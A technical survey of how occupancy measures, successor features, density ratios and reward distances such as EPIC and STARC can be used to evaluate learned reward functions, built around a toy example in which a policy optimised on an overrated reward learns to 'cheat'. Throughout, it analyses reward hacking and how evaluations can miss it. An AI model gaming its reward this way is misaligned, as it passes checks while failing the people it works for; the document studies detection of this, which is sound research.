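# Successor representations and occupancy measures as tools for evaluating learned reward functions

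## Rewards, policies and long-run state visits

In reinforcement learning, a system learns to act by trying actions and receiving scores. An occupancy measure describes how the system divides its time among the situations it can be in. A successor representation breaks this down by starting point, giving the share of later time the system will spend in each situation. A reward function is separate from both and assigns each situation a number for how good it is. The long-run value of the behaviour is the share of time spent in each situation multiplied by that situation's reward, summed over all situations.

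Separating the reward from the occupancy measure is useful when the reward itself is in doubt. Developers often learn a reward function from human judgements instead of writing it by hand, and the learned function can score individual situations accurately but still give the wrong value to the behaviour that results from maximising it. If the occupancy measure of a behaviour is known, evaluators can compute the value that a learned reward gives it without training anything new.

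### States, actions and a learned reward

The standard setting is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Once the policy is fixed, the process reduces to a table P of probabilities of moving from one state to another.

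A three-state example shows most of what can go wrong. The system starts in state A, where it can choose "work", which leads to state B, or "cheat", which leads to state C. Once in B or C, it stays there forever. B represents a task done properly, and C represents a task that only looks done. The trusted reward, which is the reward treated as correct in a comparison (such as a simulator's true reward or careful human labels), is 0 in A, 1 in B and 0 in C.

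A learned reward function, or reward model, scores states, actions or responses and is fitted to feedback. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual procedure for language models. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that they prefer response y to response y′ is σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where r is the reward function and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Fitting the model means finding the r that makes the recorded choices most probable. Only differences between rewards enter the formula, so adding the same constant to every response's score does not change the quality of the fit, and the absolute level of such a reward has no meaning on its own.

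Suppose the learned reward in the example is 0 in A, 0.9 in B and 1.2 in C. It is slightly too low for honest work and far too high for cheating.

### Return and Q-value

The return J of a policy is the expected discounted sum of its rewards, multiplied by 1 − γ:

J = (1 − γ) E[R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + …]

With γ = 0.9, the weights on successive steps are 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on. They sum to one, so J is a weighted average of the rewards and is on the same scale. The returns, Q-values and occupancies below all include the factor 1 − γ, which much of the literature omits. At γ = 0.9, a value of 0.9 here would appear as 9 in a paper that omits the factor.

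The policy that always works receives a reward of 0 on the first step, in A, and 1 on every later step, in B, so its trusted return is 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The policy that always cheats has a trusted return of 0.

The Q-value Q(s, a) is the same average for a system that starts in state s, takes action a, and follows the policy from then on. It obeys a recursion, the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) R(s, a) + γ E[Q(s′, a′)]

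Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that the policy picks there. The value of a move is a small share of the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the move leads. Most reinforcement learning algorithms solve this equation, or a close relative of it, from samples (Murphy, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning*). Q combines the reward and the dynamics into a single number, so anyone comparing rewards has to solve the recursion again from the start each time R changes.

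### The occupancy measure

The occupancy measure d(s, a) is the discounted share of time that a policy spends in state s taking action a:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The discounted occupancy measure d sums to one over all states and actions. One can sample from it by running the policy and stopping after each step with probability 1 − γ. The final state and action are a draw from d. With γ = 0.9, the average run lasts ten steps.

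The link to the return takes two lines. The expected reward at step t is Σ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) R(s, a), summed over all states and actions. Put this into the definition of J, add up over time before adding up over states, and the time sum is exactly d:

J = Σ d(s, a) R(s, a)

The identity holds for any reward function, so the same d gives a policy's return under both the trusted reward R and a learned reward R̂. The two returns differ by Σ d(s, a) [R̂(s, a) − R(s, a)]. A reward error therefore affects the policy's value in proportion to the time the policy spends where the error occurs.

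The reward in the example depends only on the state, so we can sum d over actions and write it as a function of the state alone.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted reward | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Learned reward | 0 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Occupancy, always work | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Occupancy, always cheat | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Occupancy, work 98% of the time | 0.1 | 0.882 | 0.018 |

### The successor representation

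An occupancy measure is defined for a particular policy and starting point. Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, introduced a representation that covers all starting points at once. In a small finite world, it is a matrix M with one row and one column per state. The entry in row s and column s′ is the discounted share of time the system will spend in s′ if it starts in s.

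After n steps the probabilities of being in each state are the entries of the matrix power Pⁿ. Discounting and adding gives

M = (1 − γ)(I + γP + γ²P² + …) = (1 − γ)(I − γP)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. The matrix also satisfies a Bellman equation of its own:

M = (1 − γ) I + γ P M

For the policy that always works, B and C lead only to themselves, so their rows in M are (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The row for A is one tenth of (1, 0, 0), for the present state, plus nine tenths of the row for B. This gives (0.1, 0.9, 0), the occupancy in the table. Multiplying M by the column of trusted rewards gives the values 0.9, 1 and 0 for starting in A, B and C. Multiplying M by the learned rewards gives 0.81, 0.9 and 1.2. This second calculation is an example of zero-shot policy evaluation, which means computing a known policy's value under a new reward with no further training or interaction.

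Blier, Tallec and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values*, interpret each column of M as the value function of a reward that equals 1 in that column's state and 0 everywhere else. Learning M therefore amounts to solving one reinforcement learning problem per state in parallel, and an algorithm can do this from observed transitions alone, without using any rewards. After the system moves from s to s′, the algorithm shifts the row for s towards (1 − γ) times the indicator of s plus γ times the row for s′. Blier and colleagues also note that in a finite table with deterministic rewards, learning M this way and then multiplying by R produces the same value estimates as learning the values directly. The advantage of M comes when there is a second reward to evaluate, because M does not have to be learned again.

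The successor measure, M(s, a, ·), extends the idea to a start in a given state and action, and to worlds with too many states for a table. It is the occupancy measure from that start, and averaging a reward over it gives the Q-value. In continuous spaces a learner cannot store a matrix, so it fits a function m(s, s′) that estimates how much more often s′ follows s than s′ appears in the data. The resulting values are only as accurate as this fit. Successor features also address the size problem, by tracking a few chosen features of states instead of the states themselves.

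Blier and colleagues include the present state when counting visits, whereas Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, and Murphy start at the next state. If the count starts at the next state, the working policy spends all of its time in B and has a value of 1 from A, rather than the 0.9 given by the definition above. The value defined above equals γ times their normalised value plus (1 − γ) times the reward of the present state.

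M describes only one policy in one environment. Carvalho and colleagues note that a change in the reward directly changes the values, while a change in the transitions forces large parts of the matrix to change. Because M depends on the policy, checking a learned reward through one policy's values can miss errors. In the matrix for the working policy, the row for A has a zero in column C, so the value of working from A would be the same whether the learned reward for C were 1.2 or a million.

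### Accuracy on the data and accuracy about behaviour

Suppose the data for the learned reward came from the policy that works 98% of the time. An evaluator who draws states from that policy's occupancy and compares the two rewards finds an error of 0 in A, 0.1 in B and 1.2 in C. The mean squared error is 0.882 × 0.01 + 0.018 × 1.44, or about 0.035, which looks respectable for rewards that run from 0 to 1. A pairwise comparison test, which is closer to practice with language models, also looks fairly good. If the evaluator draws pairs of states independently from the same occupancy and keeps those whose trusted rewards differ, the learned reward orders about 85% of them correctly.

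The long-run values are quite different. Under the learned reward, always working is worth 0.81 and always cheating is worth 1.08. Under the trusted reward, they are worth 0.9 and 0. A system that maximises the learned reward will therefore cheat. Its regret, the trusted return it loses by not following the best policy, is 0.9, which is all of the best policy's trusted return.

The error figure is correct, but it averages over the states in the data rather than the states the policy visits. Let κ be the largest ratio, over all states, of the policy's occupancy to the data's occupancy. Because occupancies are probability distributions, the error in the policy's return is at most the square root of the product of κ and the mean squared error on the data. For the working policy, κ is 0.9/0.882, barely above 1, and the bound is 0.19 against an actual error of 0.09. For the cheating policy, κ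 is 0.9/0.018 = 50, and the bound rises to about 1.3, which is too loose to rule out the actual error of 1.08. If the data contained no visits to C, κ would be infinite and the error on the data would put no limit on the error for the cheating policy.

Liu and colleagues make the same point for language models. A reward model is trained on one distribution of prompts and responses, but the policy trained on it generates another, which may contain many outputs that were rare or absent in the preference data. Accuracy on the first distribution doesn't guarantee accuracy on the second. The shift is also systematic, because optimisation moves the policy towards high scores and so towards outputs that the reward model overrates. In the worst case, called reward hacking, the trained policy's trusted return falls below that of the starting policy.

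### Three questions about a learned reward

Even when an evaluator judges a reward model by behaviour rather than by individual states, "accurate" can mean several things. The evaluator may be asking whether the learned reward values known policies correctly, whether it ranks them correctly, or which policy training on it would produce. A reward model that does well on known policies can still produce a bad policy in training, and one that does badly on them can produce a good policy.

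Let p be the probability that a policy works in A. Its trusted return is 0.9p and its learned return is 1.08 − 0.27p. The two are equal at p ≈ 0.92 and differ by at most 0.09 for any p between 0.9 and 1, so an evaluator who tried several policies in that range would find the values about right. But the trusted return rises with p and the learned return falls, so the learned reward ranks every pair of these policies backwards. A learned reward equal to ten times the trusted one, plus a constant, is harmless by comparison, because it ranks every pair correctly even though its values are wrong. Since preference data leave at least the constant undetermined, comparing raw values makes little sense until the two rewards are on a common scale.

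A learned reward can rank known policies correctly and still lead training to a bad policy that was not tested. If the system in A can also wait there forever, this third option earns 0 under both rewards. A test that compares only waiting and working ranks them correctly, with waiting at 0 and working at 0.81. The policy that maximises the learned reward still cheats, and the test misses this because it did not include that policy.

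The policy that training produces depends on the training procedure as well as the reward. Liu and colleagues describe the usual objective for language models, which subtracts from the reward a penalty of strength τ for moving away from a reference policy. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For the single choice in A, with the 98% policy as the reference, the best policy under this objective multiplies the reference odds of cheating by e^(0.27/τ), where 0.27 is the learned advantage of cheating over working. With the same learned reward and the same errors in it, the system cheats 2.6% of the time at τ = 1, about 23% at τ = 0.1, and about 82% at τ = 0.05.

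Recent experiments confirm that a reward model can score well on a test and still train a policy poorly. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) examines how well reward models' ranking accuracy predicts which of them trains the better language model, as judged by a separate, trusted reward model. Accuracy on RewardBench2, a public benchmark, was a much worse predictor than accuracy on prompts from the training set, and RewardBench2 accuracy correlated negatively with the improvement in trusted reward. This supports testing close to the distribution used in training, but it does not show what happens once the policy's own responses change. In robotics, *CriticHack* (2026) traces a failure to a reward model that responds to the task but not to which object the instruction names. Neither the model's aggregate accuracy nor the trained policy's success rate reveals whether the robot has learned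 to act on the wrong object. The evidence is limited to two simulated tasks, with one to eight training runs per objective, but the fault is of the same kind as the overestimated reward for state C.

*PoEM* (2026) addresses the third question directly, without using occupancy measures. It predicts the outcome of reinforcement learning on a new reward by combining policies already trained on other rewards. In one test, it predicted the outcome of training on an 8-billion-parameter reward model from policies trained on smaller ones, and needed the large model only to score a calibration set. Rewards outside the original collection were harder to predict than combinations of rewards within it. A coverage score, available before the method generates any text, helped identify the predictions worth using, but it did not work as a fixed threshold. In one collection, coverage was near zero, yet the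 method still recovered more than half of the gain from actual training because the reward models largely agreed.

### What the tools were built for

If the occupancies are exact, occupancy measures and successor representations can be used to calculate each policy's exact return under a learned reward, and sorting those returns ranks the policies. This follows from the identity J = Σ d R and needs no experiment. Experiments are needed to find out whether the approximate versions are good enough to expose the faults of a real learned reward, and most of the people who developed these tools had other goals.

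Dayan wanted states with similar successors to have similar representations, so that what a system learns about one state generalises to the other, and demonstrated the idea on a navigation task. Carvalho and colleagues survey applications including exploration, transfer between tasks, hierarchical and multi-agent learning, and models of the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, come closest to the present use. They describe the successor representation as a theoretical basis for evaluating a policy under varying rewards, but their aim is zero-shot reinforcement learning, which means producing a good policy for a new reward with no further training or planning. In that setting the new reward is correct by definition, so any shortfall in the resulting behaviour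 is evidence against the representation. To check a learned reward, the representation must be reliable enough that a bad result can be evidence against the reward.

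## Evaluating known policies with successor features

Successor features replace a row of the successor representation, which has one entry per state, with a short vector. An evaluator chooses a few numerical features of each state and action, φ(s, a), such as the distance to a target or whether a gripper holds an object. The successor features ψ(s, a) of a policy are the discounted average of the features it will meet after starting in s and taking action a:

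ψ(s, a) = (1 − γ) E[φ(s₀, a₀) + γ φ(s₁, a₁) + γ² φ(s₂, a₂) + …], with s₀ = s and a₀ = a

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced this general form, without the factor 1 − γ, and noted that it obeys a Bellman equation:

ψ(s, a) = (1 − γ) φ(s, a) + γ E[ψ(s′, a′)]

This is the equation for Q-values with features in place of the reward, so any algorithm that learns values can also learn ψ. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, r(s, a) = φ(s, a)·w, the weights are the same at every step and come out of the expectation:

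Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) E[φ(s₀, a₀)·w + γ φ(s₁, a₁)·w + …] = ψ(s, a)·w

If each state-action pair has its own feature, ψ is the successor measure and w is the list of rewards. Using fewer features takes less computation, but the result can be wrong.

### Comparing two rewards on a panel of policies

To check a learned reward in this way, an evaluator needs a panel of known policies and a trusted reward for at least a sample of states. The procedure has four steps:

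1. Learn ψ for each policy in the panel from observed transitions. This step uses no rewards.
2. Score a sample of states and actions with both rewards, and fit each set of scores to φ by linear regression. This gives weights ŵ for the learned reward and w for the trusted one.
3. Average each policy's ψ over its starting states and actions, then multiply the average by ŵ and by w. The results estimate the policy's learned and trusted returns.
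4. Put the returns on a common scale, compare them, and see whether the two rewards rank the policies in the same order.

The first step takes almost all the work, and a new reward model requires repeating only the other three. *Distributional Successor Features Enable Zero-Shot Policy Optimization* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also describes evaluation under a new reward as a linear regression. The full procedure follows from the mathematics, but the experiments described below test only parts of it.

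### Errors in ψ and errors outside the span

The estimated return can be wrong because ψ is inaccurate, or because the learned reward R̂ is not a weighted sum of the features. Let e(s, a) = R̂(s, a) − φ(s, a)·ŵ be the part of the learned reward that the regression leaves over. Let ψ̂ be the estimate of ψ, with both averaged over the starting states and actions. Then

actual return − estimated return = (ψ − ψ̂)·ŵ + Σ d(s, a) e(s, a)

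The size of the first term is at most the largest error in any one successor feature times the sum of the absolute weights. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Rates for Asynchronous TD Learning with Markovian Data* (2026) gives a sample size, from a single trajectory, that keeps this error small for every reward whose absolute weights sum to less than a chosen limit. The evaluator can therefore pick the weights after collecting the data, if the data cover what the evaluated policy does. *Full-Gradient Successor Feature Learning for Multi-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) remarks that convergence has received little analysis when a neural network estimates ψ, and proves it for one algorithm under stated stability conditions. When the evaluator compares two rewards, part of the error cancels, because the same ψ̂ multiplies both sets of weights and only the difference ŵ − w scales its errors.

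The second term is the span error. The span of the features is the set of all rewards that are weighted sums of them. The regression makes e small on average over the scored sample, but the policy may visit different states.

The three-state example, in which the learned reward overrates state C but not state B, shows how much this can hide. Suppose that state A has one feature and that B and C share another, perhaps because the feature records only that the task looks finished. The evaluator takes the scored sample from the policy that works 98% of the time, so visits to B outnumber visits to C by 49 to 1. The regression must give both states the same learned reward, and the best fit is 0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 1.2 = 0.906. Both policies spend a tenth of their time in A and the rest in a state with the shared feature, so they have the same ψ and both score 0.9 × 0.906 = 0.8154.

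| | Always work | Always cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Learned return, exact | 0.81 | 1.08 |
| Learned return, shared feature | 0.8154 | 0.8154 |
| Trusted return, exact | 0.9 | 0 |
| Trusted return, shared feature | 0.882 | 0.882 |

The reversal has disappeared. The two policies look equally good under either reward, and the difference of 0.07 between the rewards looks like a slight miscalibration. Here ψ is exact, so more transitions wouldn't help. The overall fit doesn't reveal the problem either, since the regression explains about 98% of the variance of the learned reward in the sample. Individual residuals are more informative than the average. In C, the residual is 0.29 for the learned reward and −0.98 for the trusted one.

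*Full-Gradient Successor Feature Learning* describes an extension that drops the assumption that reward is linear in the features. It tracks how often each whole feature vector will occur, so it can evaluate a policy under any function of the features. It would still fail here, because every function of the features gives B and C the same reward. Barreto and colleagues point out that the linear form can in principle represent any reward, since one of the features can be the reward itself. Adding a learned reward as a feature removes the span error but gives up the method's main advantage. The new feature's successor feature is the policy's Q-value under the learned reward, which the evaluator has to learn from scratch.

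### Generalised policy improvement

Generalised policy improvement goes some way towards finding bad policies that the panel does not include. In each state, it looks at every action and every policy in the panel, and takes the action with the highest Q-value that any of them gives:

π(s) = argmaxₐ maxᵢ ψᵢ(s, a)·ŵ

Suppose the panel contains one policy that always works and one that waits in A forever, and that each state has its own feature. Neither policy ever cheats, but ψ(s, a) also covers actions that the policy would not choose. Cheating once in A leaves the system stuck in C, even if it follows the working policy afterwards. The working policy's Q-value for cheating in A is therefore 1.08 under the learned reward, against 0.81 for working, so generalised policy improvement picks cheating. Multiplying the same ψ by the trusted reward gives 0. The evaluator has found the fault without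 a cheating policy in the panel, though this works only if the data include examples of cheating from A. The method also considers only one departure from the panel at a time. If cheating took two consecutive steps and every policy in the panel would undo the first, no Q-value would reflect the gain.

Barreto and colleagues prove that if every estimated Q-value is within ε of the correct one, the new policy's value is at least that of the best policy in the panel minus 2ε/(1 − γ). This holds from every state and action. At γ = 0.9 the penalty is 20ε, so errors of 0.01 allow a loss of 0.2. A second theorem compares the new policy with the optimal one for the weights ŵ, when each policy in the panel is optimal for some weights wⱼ of its own. With returns on the scale used here, the shortfall is at most

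2 φₘₐₓ minⱼ ‖ŵ − wⱼ‖ + 2ε/(1 − γ)

where φₘₐₓ is the greatest length of any feature vector. A panel trained on rewards similar to the learned one thus gives a good idea of the highest learned return available. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2019) extends the guarantees to rewards outside the span. All of these results concern the reward that selects the actions. If that reward is the learned one, they place no limit on how low the trusted return can fall.

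In the original experiments, Barreto and colleagues trained a system on a sequence of 250 navigation tasks whose rewards changed, and its average return was more than double that of an earlier method for reusing policies. A simulated arm trained on 4 target positions also got better at reaching the other 8. These are good results for transfer, but they don't show whether the method can detect a bad reward.

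### Successor features inside reward learning

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) used generalised policy improvement while learning a reward from people's choices between short segments of behaviour. Researchers usually assume that people prefer the segment with the higher sum of rewards. Knox and colleagues instead assumed that people prefer the segment with the lower regret, which is the total loss from choosing its actions over the best available ones. Computing regret exactly requires the optimal policy's values under the candidate reward, and that reward changes with every training update.

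Their algorithm avoids solving for a new policy each time. Before training, it draws reward weights at random, finds the optimal policy for each draw, and stores that policy's successor features, until 300 draws in a row produce nothing new. During training, it approximates the optimal values under the current candidate reward with the highest value any stored policy achieves, smoothed to make it differentiable. For the main task, a delivery van on a 10 × 10 grid, the stored policies came from 70 sampled reward functions. Knox and colleagues removed every policy that was optimal for the true reward, so that the stored set would not already contain an optimal policy for the task.

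The approximation was good enough to learn from. With artificial preferences in 100 random grid worlds, the regret model reached near-optimal true returns more often than the summed-reward model at every dataset size. With 1,812 preferences from 50 people, the regret model did so more often when training sets were small, and both models succeeded when training sets were large. This is indirect evidence for successor features, because the experiments compared two theories of human preference and didn't isolate the approximation error. The rewards were also linear in known features, which rules out span error. To evaluate each learned reward, Knox and colleagues computed its optimal policy in full and measured that policy's true return.

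They leave open which policies belong in the panel. Their intuition is that it should be diverse and include some policies that do fairly well under the rewards in question. One of their suggestions, training a policy on the current learned reward and adding it to the panel, suits an evaluator particularly well.

The same work shows that an unknown constant in a learned reward is harmless only if the task cannot end early. For example, if the van receives a reward of -1 at every step until it reaches its goal, adding 2 to each step's reward does not change comparisons between segments of equal length, but it makes the best policy avoid the goal forever. An evaluator can account for this by including a constant feature that becomes zero once the task ends. The constant's successor feature is then the discounted share of time before the end.

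*Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019) comes closer to a direct check of learned rewards. Its algorithm uses successor features to sample many reward functions consistent with preferences over demonstrations, without solving for a policy each time. The sampled rewards give a policy a range of returns, and the low end of that range is a high-confidence lower bound on its performance. On Atari games, these bounds helped rank policies accurately without access to the score, and the results suggest they may also help detect reward hacking. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) develops the approach further. Such bounds measure disagreement among rewards that share the same features. If B and C have the same features, every sampled reward gives working and cheating the same value, and the bounds look reassuringly close.

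### Logged data and density ratios

Often the evaluator has only a log from another policy. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) estimates ψ from such a log in closed form. A regularised regression finds the matrix T that best predicts the next step's features from the present ones, with the next action drawn from the policy under evaluation. Then ψ = (1 − γ)(I − γT)⁻¹φ, which is the formula for the successor representation with T in place of the transition table. The formula is exact if the expected next features are a linear function of the present ones.

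An alternative is to re-weight the logged data. The density ratio ρ(s, a) is the policy's occupancy of a state-action pair divided by that pair's share of the data. The policy's return under any reward R is the average of ρ(s, a) R(s, a) over the data. In data from the 98% policy, the ratio for the cheating policy is 1 in A, 0 in B and 50 in C, so the average of ρR̂ is 0.018 × 50 × 1.2 = 1.08, which is the cheating policy's correct return under R̂. But the estimate is very noisy. In a sample of 100 independent draws from these data, each visit to C adds 0.6 to the estimate, and there is a 16% chance that the sample contains no visits to C and the estimate is 0.

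*Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (Asadulaev, Bobrin et al., 2026) derives an exact link between this ratio and the successor measure. A policy's occupancy is its successor measure averaged over starting points. Dividing both by the data distribution shows that the ratio, ρ, is the average of m, the successor measure relative to the data. A forward-backward representation approximates m for a whole family of policies, so each policy's ratio can be estimated without further training. Asadulaev and colleagues used these ratios to choose policies for new tasks. On 16 simulated control tasks, the average return was 627.2, compared with 592.5 for the standard way of choosing policies. They took the rewards as given, so the experiments did not test whether the ratios can expose a faulty reward function.

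Asadulaev and colleagues make two choices that would need to change for that purpose. First, they set the ratio to zero wherever the data contain no visits, which is prudent when choosing a policy. But if the data contained no visits to C, the cheating policy's learned return would come out as 0, equal to its trusted return, and the evaluation would miss the fault. Second, they rescale the ratios to average about 1 in each batch, which stabilises their search but removes a warning sign. Without rescaling, the exact ratios would average 0.1 over the data instead of 1, because the policy spends 90% of its time outside the data.

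The connection goes back to *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Marginalized Importance Sampling* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2021), which computes density ratios for one policy at a time from its successor features. The paper proves that re-weighting the logged rewards by these ratios gives the same return as regressing the rewards onto φ and multiplying by ψ. These ratios therefore do not correct span error. When B and C share a feature, the estimated ratio for the cheating policy is 1 everywhere, and the re-weighted learned return is again 0.8154.

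Fujimoto and colleagues also ran the experiment closest to zero-shot evaluation of many rewards. They generated 1,000 reward functions from randomly initialised neural networks and compared each estimated return with the average from 100 real runs. Their ratios had the lowest error of the density-ratio methods tested on more than 80% of the rewards, and on more than 98% in the hardest task, a simulated humanoid. The test measured errors in value, not whether the methods ranked policies correctly. Random rewards also have no particular tendency to be wrong in the states an optimised policy visits. The Atari results are less encouraging, because on most games the return of the data-collecting policy was a better estimate than any of the methods produced, although that policy differed from the evaluated one only by taking random actions 10% of the time.

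### When the average hides bad runs

Successor features and density ratios both give an expected return. The policy that works 98% of the time returns 0.9 on those runs and 0 on the other 2%, so its trusted return is 0.882. A system that does slightly imperfect work on every run could have the same trusted return. The policy's occupancy measure averages the two kinds of run, and no reward applied to that average can separate them.

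Wiltzer, Farebrother and colleagues (2024), in *A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation*, describe each run separately by its discounted share of time in each state. Their distributional successor measure is the probability distribution of these shares across runs. Applying a reward function to each run's shares gives the whole distribution of returns, again without further training. This requires the reward to be a fixed function of the state, which a reward model usually is. In practice, they approximate the distribution with a set of generators, each of which produces states from one possible future.

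They tested this on a pendulum and on a grid with random wind, using rewards that were not used in training. For one reward on the grid, the first of two policies had the higher mean return, but the second had the better average over its worst 40% of runs. The method identified both correctly, whereas a method that estimates only means can give only one ranking of the policies. Because all generators carry equal weight, rarer outcomes need more generators if each is to have its own, and an outcome with a 2% chance needs at least 50.

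When evaluating a learned reward, an evaluator must use the trusted reward to select the tail. In the example, the worst 2% of runs under the trusted reward are the ones that cheat. These runs score highest under the learned reward, with a return of 1.08 each, so an evaluator who looked at the lowest learned returns would see only honest runs, which return 0.81.

### Running the policies instead

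If the evaluator can run the policies, it is usually simpler to run them, store the states they visit, and score those states with both rewards. Stored runs can be reused like ψ, since a new reward model only has to score the same states. They have no span error and no error from learning ψ. Fujimoto et al. and Wiltzer et al. both judge their own estimates against real runs. The weakness of stored runs is sampling noise. In 100 runs of the 98% policy, there is a 13% chance of seeing no cheating.

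Trusted labels can cost more than computation, and paying people to score every state of every run may be too expensive. Sampling from the occupancy measure requires fewer labels, because each run stops at a random step and only its last state needs a label. When there are many policies to evaluate, successor features can need even fewer, because the same labelled sample can be used for all of them. That saving depends on the trusted reward being close to a linear combination of the features.

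Successor features have a clearer advantage when running the policies is dangerous, slow or impossible. One could instead learn a model of the environment and run the policies inside it, but Zhu and colleagues stress that small errors at each step accumulate over a long run. In the experiments by Wiltzer and colleagues, such simulated runs gave poor estimates of the distribution of returns. Successor features avoid this accumulation of errors by predicting the long-run average directly. They also supply values for every action in every state, which generalised policy improvement needs and runs from the usual starting point do not provide.

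An evaluator who has many reward models and can also do some real runs can use ψ to find the policies on which the rewards disagree most, then run those policies. This screening cannot find a fault that the features do not capture, because such a fault produces no disagreement. The evaluator should therefore reserve some runs for policies chosen without the screening, starting with the one trained on the learned reward.

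## Measuring the distance between two reward functions: EPIC, DARD and STARC

A distance between reward functions gives a single number for how much a learned reward disagrees with a trusted one, without training a policy on either. It is meant to cover every policy, whereas a panel of known policies tests the learned reward only on the policies in the panel. To be useful, this number must be zero whenever the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, however much their values differ.

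### Rewards that differ in their numbers but not in their rankings

Multiplying a reward by a positive constant does not change how it ranks policies. Potential shaping is a less obvious change with the same property. Choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and replace R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The reward now also depends on the next state s′. Each step adds the discounted potential of the state it enters and subtracts the potential of the state it leaves. After discounting, the potential added at one step cancels with the potential subtracted at the next. Over a whole run, only the potential of the starting state remains, so every policy's return changes by the same amount.

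In the three-state example, with γ = 0.9, let the potential be 5 at B and 0 elsewhere. Shaping then adds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 to the reward for moving from A to B and subtracts 5 − 4.5 = 0.5 from the reward for each later step in B. The working policy's trusted return is still 0.1 × 4.5 + 0.9 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.9, and the cheating policy's return is still 0 because it never enters B. Although this change is harmless, the mean squared error between the original trusted reward and its shaped version is about 2.2 on data from the policy that works 98% of the time. That is more than 60 times the error of the learned reward that makes the system cheat, which is 0.035 on the same data.

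*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) builds on the result that, in a fixed environment, two rewards rank all policies identically exactly when they differ by some combination of positive scaling, potential shaping and redistribution over next states. Redistribution changes how an action's reward depends on the next state while keeping the action's expected reward the same. For example, if an action leads to B or C with equal probability, a reward of 1 for B and 0 for C is equivalent to a reward of 0.5 for either.

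For two reward functions, ranking all policies alike is a stronger condition than agreeing on the best one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that different rewards can have the same optimal policy, so we cannot tell them apart by observing that policy. Such rewards may still rank all the other policies differently, which matters if the environment changes and the best policy is no longer available.

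### The occupancy polytope and Goodhart's law

The occupancy measures of all policies form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces. Its corners are occupancy measures of deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. Since J = Σ d R, a reward is a linear function on this polytope, and finding the best policy means moving as far as possible in the reward's direction. Any part of the reward vector perpendicular to the polytope has no effect on how the reward ranks policies. Two rewards can therefore be compared by projecting both onto the space the polytope occupies and measuring the angle between them, which is zero exactly when they rank all policies alike.

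If the system in the example can also wait in A, the polytope is a triangle. Its corners, as shares of time in A, B and C, are (1, 0, 0) for waiting, (0.1, 0.9, 0) for working and (0.1, 0, 0.9) for cheating. The angle between the trusted and learned rewards is about 74°. Suppose training starts at the waiting corner and always moves in the direction that raises the learned return fastest. Time in B and C then increases in the ratio 2 to 5, and the trusted return rises from 0 to 0.26 while the learned return rises from 0 to 1.00. The path then meets the edge between working and cheating, because the system must spend at least a tenth of its time in A. From there, the learned return can rise only by replacing time in B with time in C. It rises by another 0.08 by the cheating corner, while the trusted return falls back to 0.

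Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain Goodhart's law this way. The law says that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people optimise for it. While the path runs through the interior of the polytope, the trusted return also improves as long as the angle is below 90°. Each time the path hits a face, it must turn, and the new direction may lower the trusted return. To see how often this happens, Karwowski and colleagues sampled small grid worlds, trees and random environments, and made imperfect proxies by blending each true reward with a second, random one. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases.

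They also derive a rule for stopping training before the trusted return falls. If θ is an upper bound on the angle, training should stop once the learned return gained per unit of distance travelled in the polytope drops below sin θ times the length of the projected learned reward. In the triangle, the gain per unit of distance is 0.88 at first and 0.21 along the edge. With θ = 74°, the threshold is 0.85, so training stops on reaching the edge. This avoids the fall but leaves the trusted return at 0.26, when 0.9 was possible. An evaluator who wrongly believed the angle to be at most 10° would set the threshold at 0.15 and let training continue to the cheating corner. In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It also requires a trustworthy bound on the angle, and a distance between rewards is one way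 to get one.

### EPIC: comparison without a model of the environment

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed the first distance of this kind, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). It begins by converting each reward to a canonical form, a standard version that is the same for all rewards that differ only by potential shaping:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

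S and S′ are states drawn independently from one chosen distribution, and A is an action drawn from another. If the reward contains a potential, the average reward for leaving each of s and s′ reflects that state's potential. The formula uses these averages to cancel both potentials, and its last term removes any constant.

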